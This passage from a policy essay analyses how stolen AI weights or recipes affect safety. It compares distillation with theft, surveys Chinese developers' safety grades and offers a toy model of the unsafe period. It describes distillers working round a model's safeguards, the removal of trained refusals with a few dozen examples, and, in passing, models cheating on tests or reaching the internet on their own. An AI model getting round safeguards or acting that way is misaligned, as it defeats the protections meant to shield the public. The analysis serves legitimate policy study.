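A university laboratory could answer part of the question more cheaply by distilling a model that refuses dangerous requests into three copies of a small student model. It would train the first copy only on programming tasks, the second also on dangerous requests and the teacher's refusals, and the third on the same requests with the refusals filtered out. The experiment would show how many safeguards disappear when nobody tries to remove them, but not what Alibaba or Moonshot did.

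### How a theft of weights would differ

| | Distillation | Stolen weights |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | The recipient's own base model | The originator's finished model |
| Abilities | Those that the prompts call on, often imperfectly | All of them |
| Trained refusals | Only those that the copier collects and keeps | Present until someone removes or weakens them |
| Dangerous knowledge | What the teacher reveals despite the originator's safeguards | Everything the model learned |
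| What the originator can do | Ban accounts, block requests or alter answers | Nothing to the copy |
| Later versions | Open to new queries once customers can use them | Require another theft |

Distillation lets the original developer interfere with the copying. Anthropic says that Z.ai tried to copy Claude Fable 5's hacking skills but found that the model's safeguards made the attempt less effective. According to CNN Chile, Z.ai then switched to an older Claude model and one from another developer. Someone who had stolen Fable's weights would not have faced that obstacle. The NSA, CISA and FBI also advise American companies that suspect distillation to subtly alter their models' answers so that they are less useful as training data.

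In October Anthropic said that, because of new defences, distillers were extracting 90% to 99% less of Claude's reasoning, according to Reuters' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*. The figure is Anthropic's own, and the company expects distillers to keep trying to get round the defences.

Distilled models are therefore an unreliable guide to stolen ones. They probably understate how much capability a theft of weights would transfer, because a student learns only part of what its teacher can do. They are also misleading about trained safeguards, because a stolen model starts out with the original's refusals, which a student may never acquire.

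The distillation cases are a better guide to what might follow the theft of a recipe. Someone who steals a recipe still has to train a model, and can leave out the safety training just as a distiller can leave out the refusals. Several of the accused firms' models have weak safeguards, which suggests that the thief may well build a capable model without protecting it to the originator's standard, even though the techniques for training refusals are public.

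## What the recipient knows and wants

The fourth premise, that the recipient doesn't already have equivalent safety practices and won't soon build them, can hold for three reasons. The recipient may not know how to do better (*ignorance*). It may know how but prefer not to, because safety work takes time or because it wants the model to do harm (*unwillingness*). Or nobody may be able to make it do better (*unaccountability*). Only ignorance depends on safety being tacit, and a lack of unwritten knowledge is probably not why a company leaves out safety training whose methods are public.

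Unwillingness and unaccountability are easy to confuse because they often occur together. Suppose a company's managers care only about profit, but test their models because a scandal would drive customers away. They are unwilling but accountable. If they ran a secret project that no customer or court could reach, they would probably stop testing, even though they knew and wanted the same things as before.

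### A full manual and a willing teacher

To see how much the thief's ignorance matters, suppose that along with the weights, the thief receives everything the originator has written about safety and the help of an experienced member of the originator's safety staff, who answers every question honestly. In practice the teaching would take time, as the car workers at Fremont found, but assume that it works perfectly.

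A criminal group would hardly change its behaviour. It stole the model to do things that the originator's safeguards prevent, and trained refusals are easy to remove. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) cites a finding by the UK's AI Security Institute that a few dozen training examples can remove them in minutes. People have already deliberately removed refusals from thousands of open-weight models, and a teacher wouldn't have stopped them. The criminals might find the manual useful, because they could learn from the originator's test reports which kinds of attack the model is best at. They would probably adopt a few precautions, such as ways to keep an AI agent from leaking their own passwords.

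A state laboratory has more mixed interests. An intelligence agency that wants to break into foreign networks will remove any refusals that get in the way, but it doesn't want the model to disobey its operators, get onto the internet by itself or help a terrorist at home. It would study the manual's guidance on monitoring and containment and skip the part about refusing to write attack software. The teacher would make an accident less likely without making the agency's intended use any safer for its targets.

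A state's priorities can also change. Singer and Sheehan (2025), in *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, find that China's leaders favour economic growth when they think the country is technologically vulnerable and reassert control when they feel strong. If that pattern held for theft, a state would have the most reason to steal a model when it felt behind, which is when it would be least inclined to slow down for safety. A successful theft might then make it confident enough to tighten the rules. This is speculative, and the control Singer and Sheehan describe has been largely ideological, which is different from testing whether a model can help make a weapon.

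A competent rival would learn the most from the teacher, but it is probably also the least dangerous of the three recipients. It has customers and safety staff, and it doesn't want its product to cause a disaster. If it has never seen a model cheat on a test in a certain way, it can learn from the teacher what to look for. Its managers would still weigh each precaution against a later launch, but they would at least know what they were giving up by skipping one.

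Governments have occasionally taught other countries how to make nuclear weapons safer. In the early 1960s the United States shared with the Soviet Union the idea of the permissive action link, a coded lock that prevents anyone from arming a nuclear weapon without authorisation. It did so because Americans were safer if nobody could set off a Soviet weapon by mistake or without orders. In *Keep your enemies safer*, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding (2024) argues that simple safety technologies like this were easy to share because the general idea was enough. He argues that sharing more complex ones requires scientists to pass on tacit knowledge, and that they need to trust one another before they can do so without giving away weapons secrets. The United States shared complex safety technologies with Russia after the Cold War but withheld them from China and Pakistan.

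RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) draws on the same precedent. It warns that help with AI safety could also advance Chinese capabilities, and suggests that cooperation on risk management protocols or incident reporting may be safer than technical work. That is sensible advice for a government, but it favours the parts of safety that people can already write down and would leave the skills that are hardest to copy with the originator.

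### The pressures a thief escapes

Besides knowledge and good intentions, lawful developers have outside pressure to act safely. Bengio and colleagues point out that people who stole a model would not face the "reputational, legal, or commercial constraints" that give AI companies a reason to deploy their models safely. Thieves would lack this accountability even if they knew everything the original developer's safety staff know.

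It applies most fully to criminals. They have no brand to protect, and the law already forbids what they plan to do. *The Open-Weight Paradox* notes that liability gives commercial actors an incentive to be careful but doesn't address non-commercial misuse. Under the EU's revised product liability rules, for example, a company that deploys a modified model can be liable for the harm it causes. A gang that uses the model only for its own attacks supplies no product, so those rules don't apply to it.

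A rival that sold a stolen model under its own name would escape much less accountability, because its customers could still leave and its government could still fine it. But it would have a new reason to avoid outside testers, who might recognise the model. A state laboratory answers to its government, which is likely to be strict about leaks and much less strict about harm to foreigners.

How much a thief gains by escaping these pressures depends on how strong they are. Brundage and colleagues credit competitive, reputational and legal pressures with getting most leading developers to do some safety testing, though they find participation neither universal nor consistent. The *AI Safety Index* (July 2026), published by the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, finds that despite these pressures, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges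 to pause on their own if their models approached certain danger limits. Some now make a pause depend on what their competitors do. An originator's customers and regulators therefore seem able to get it to test a model, but not necessarily to stop developing one.

### Chinese developers' own safety practice

American officials worry at least as much about theft by China as about theft by criminals. Chinese AI companies are not known to have stolen any weights, but they are a good test of the premise, because a theft would be less dangerous if the recipient already had adequate safety practices.

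Some Chinese developers do take precautions. Besides the cuts to offensive cyber abilities at Tencent and Moonshot, Ding and Anderson report that Z.ai reviewed the security of GLM-5.3 and warned organisations about weaknesses in their systems before it published the weights in August. Tencent's chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, said in November that models' cyber abilities, and soon their biological ones, would reach a point where they could do real harm. Yao used to work at OpenAI, so he is an example of how knowledge of these risks can move between countries without theft.

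It is unclear how much ability the companies removed. Xiaojian Li, who founded Fangcun AI, the Beijing safety group that tested DeepSeek's model, said that removing attack material from training balanced cost and effectiveness well, but that no existing method could eliminate the risk. Despite Z.ai's precautions, GLM-5.3 could still turn fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks. Even so, the companies' actions are evidence against simple ignorance, because a developer that reduces a model's hacking skill before release understands that the skill is dangerous and knows at least one way to limit it.

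The Chinese government has also begun to apply pressure. On 16 October the commerce ministry proposed export controls on 40 technologies. The controls would ban the export of 14 and require licences for the other 26, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). The proposal was open for comment for a month, but exporters had to start registering the affected technologies immediately. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) counts 23 AI technologies among the 40, including the weights of models above certain thresholds. The ministry said it wanted to prevent non-state actors from attacking critical infrastructure and to keep AI under human control. In early November an official at China's economic planning agency said the country was speeding up new safety standards for AI developers.

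These rules could make Chinese companies more accountable, but they may not change what the Chinese state does. An export ban keeps a powerful hacking model away from foreigners but doesn't stop a Chinese agency from using it. Charles Li, an analyst at the security firm TeamT5, thinks Beijing increasingly regards such capabilities as strategic assets. The government could believe this and also fear misuse. If so, it would restrain companies and criminals much more than its own laboratories.

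Comparisons between developers mostly find weaker safety practices in China, but some Western companies also score poorly. For the *AI Safety Index*, seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence available up to 3 June. On a scale where 4 is an A, Anthropic came first with 2.66, a C+. Z.ai scored 0.88 and Alibaba Cloud 0.87, both a D−, while DeepSeek failed with 0.47. The American company xAI and the French company Mistral also failed, with 0.65 and 0.33. The Future of Life Institute concludes that inadequate safety is "a global problem, not a regional one".

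The effect of a theft on safety therefore depends on both parties. If DeepSeek stole a model from Anthropic, the model would move to a company with a much lower grade. If Alibaba stole one from xAI, it would move to a company graded 0.22 higher. The grades are too rough for such a small gap to mean much, but they undermine the assumption that the originator is always safer than the thief.

None of the three Chinese companies had published a full safety framework, and the reviewers thought the companies' grades largely reflected Chinese regulation rather than their own leadership on safety. The reviewers called relying on the government for a strategy against the most extreme risks "complete passivity". Practices that exist to satisfy a regulator may not extend to a stolen model that the company hides from that regulator. If the state had ordered the theft, the company might not need to hide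 the model, but the regulator might not want to inspect it.

Most of this evidence comes from the companies themselves. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that the grades are based largely on public documents and company disclosures, supplemented by a survey that Alibaba, DeepSeek, xAI and Mistral didn't answer. All three companies that failed are among those four, so their grades may be partly due to not answering. But that can't be the only reason for the low grades, because Z.ai answered the survey and scored almost the same as Alibaba, which didn't.

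Other studies have the same weakness. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) found a published safety framework for only one of five agents from companies incorporated in China, compared with half of all 30 agents it covered. It cautions that the Chinese companies may not publicly document what they do. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) says that Chinese laboratories acknowledge tests for dangerous capabilities but have not adopted them systematically, though the Shanghai AI Laboratory was already using methods similar to American and British ones. As of January 2026, Brundage and colleagues knew of no Chinese system that outsiders had tested before its release. Western frameworks are hard to check too. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel note in *Beyond the Binary* (2025) that nobody outside a company can verify whether it follows its framework or whether the framework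 works.

The Chinese companies probably know about many of these gaps. Staff from Alibaba, Tencent and MiniMax contributed to the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a largely Chinese-written study published in November that assessed how well 24 countries had prepared for risks from advanced AI. The study found most countries fairly strong on institutions but weaker on technical evaluation, verification and accountability. Fewer than 30% had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses. One of the study's leaders, Zeng Yi, also sat on the Future of Life Institute's panel, so the two assessments are not fully independent.

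A company whose staff help describe a gap in safety practice almost certainly knows about it. The company may still lack the judgment to close the gap, and public documents wouldn't show this. But the available evidence suggests that Chinese developers' safety practice is weaker more because of their priorities and weak outside checks than because they lack knowledge. The fourth premise is therefore plausible for some of them, but mostly for reasons that don't depend on safety being tacit.

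### How long the unsafe period lasts

A simple model based on the two rebuild times, *C* for capability and *S* for safety, can combine the three causes. If the recipient starts on both as soon as it has the stolen files, and uses the model as soon as it works, the unsafe period is

*U* = max(0, *S* − *C*).

In words, *U* is the difference between the two times, or zero if safety is ready first.

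*S* depends on what the recipient knows and how hard it tries. If an adequate practice takes *W* person-months of work and the recipient assigns *n* people to it, *S* is roughly *W* / *n*. This is crude, because doubling the staff rarely halves the time, but it separates the effect of knowledge from the effect of effort. Ignorance increases *W*, and a good teacher reduces it. An unwilling recipient assigns fewer people, and if it assigns none, *S* never ends, however small *W* is. Outside pressure can increase *n*.

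The numbers in this table are invented:

| Recipient and what it stole | Work needed (*W*) | Staff (*n*) | *S* | *C* | Unsafe period (*U*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State laboratory, weights | 120 person-months | 12 | 10 months | 1 month | 9 months |
| Criminal group, weights | 120 person-months | 0 | Never | 2 months | As long as it uses the model |
| Rival, recipe | 60 person-months | 10 | 6 months | 8 months | None |
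| The same rival, weights | 60 person-months | 10 | 6 months | 1 month | 5 months |

The rival has less safety work to do than the state laboratory because it already has half of an adequate practice. Its safety staff need six months to finish the rest. If the rival steals a recipe, it takes eight months to prepare and train a model, so the staff finish before the model runs. If it steals weights, the same staff, with the same intentions, have only one month before the model runs, which leaves an unsafe period of five months.

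Stealing weights is the worst case because the recipient skips the months of training in which it could have built its safety practice. For a recipient that does build one, once *C* is shorter than *S*, each further month the theft takes off *C* adds a month to *U*. For the criminals, a shorter *C* only makes the danger start sooner.

If each recipient had the teacher, and this cut the work needed by two-thirds, the state laboratory's *S* would fall to a little over three months, and its unsafe period would fall from nine months to just over two. The rival with stolen weights would be unsafe for one month instead of five. Nothing would change for the criminals, because they do none of the work.

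### Why a recipient might not wait

In the model, the recipient is assumed to use the stolen capability as soon as it works, but it could wait. If the state laboratory left the weights unused for nine months while its safety staff caught up, *U* would be zero. If it doesn't wait, either it wrongly believes its safety practice is already adequate, or it has decided to go ahead anyway.

Tacit knowledge matters most for the first of these. A laboratory that knows what it lacks can wait, hire people or leave the riskiest uses until later. But an inexperienced team may be unable to tell that its own practice is poor. It might run a public set of tests, get good scores and conclude after a month that it was ready. Even a well-meaning recipient can be dangerous in this way, and neither the recipient nor anyone watching it would have an obvious reason to worry.

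The decision not to wait has more to do with incentives. At the recent pace of progress, a stolen model would stay ahead of freely available ones for perhaps three to six months, so a laboratory that waited nine months would have little left to gain from the theft. A recipient that stole the model to get ahead will find it very hard to wait, while one that wanted it for research, or to learn what a rival could do, has less to lose.

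### What the model leaves out

*U* is measured in months, but a month can be much more dangerous in one recipient's hands than in another's. A state laboratory that ran the stolen model on isolated computers might cause no harm in nine months, while a criminal group could do a great deal of harm in a week. The model behind *U* also treats safety as either adequate or not, whereas most recipients would improve gradually. A recipient of finished weights starts with the trained refusals, and some would leave them on. Bengio and colleagues expect that many users of open-weight models have neither the skill nor the incentive to remove safeguards, but few people who steal a model would fit that description.

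The rival with the stolen recipe also looks safer in the table than it would be. Its staff can write tests and monitoring software while the model is training, but they can't finish testing until training ends. Suppose four of its six months of safety work can be done in advance and the other two require the finished model. The rival then has an unsafe period of two months, unless it delays its launch. With stolen weights the unsafe period is still five months, so the time spent training shortens it by three months instead of five.

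A recipient may also pass the model on. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) warns that a thief could strip the safeguards from a stolen model and redistribute it at scale. The original thief's safety practice would then hardly matter, because each new user would have their own *C* and *S*, and some would be like the criminals in the table. A careful state laboratory with poor computer security could therefore be nearly as dangerous as a careless one.

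Finally, the model leaves out the originator's response. As Aschenbrenner warned, a developer that loses its lead may cut corners on safety. It would then be less safe, even though the theft removed none of its safety knowledge.
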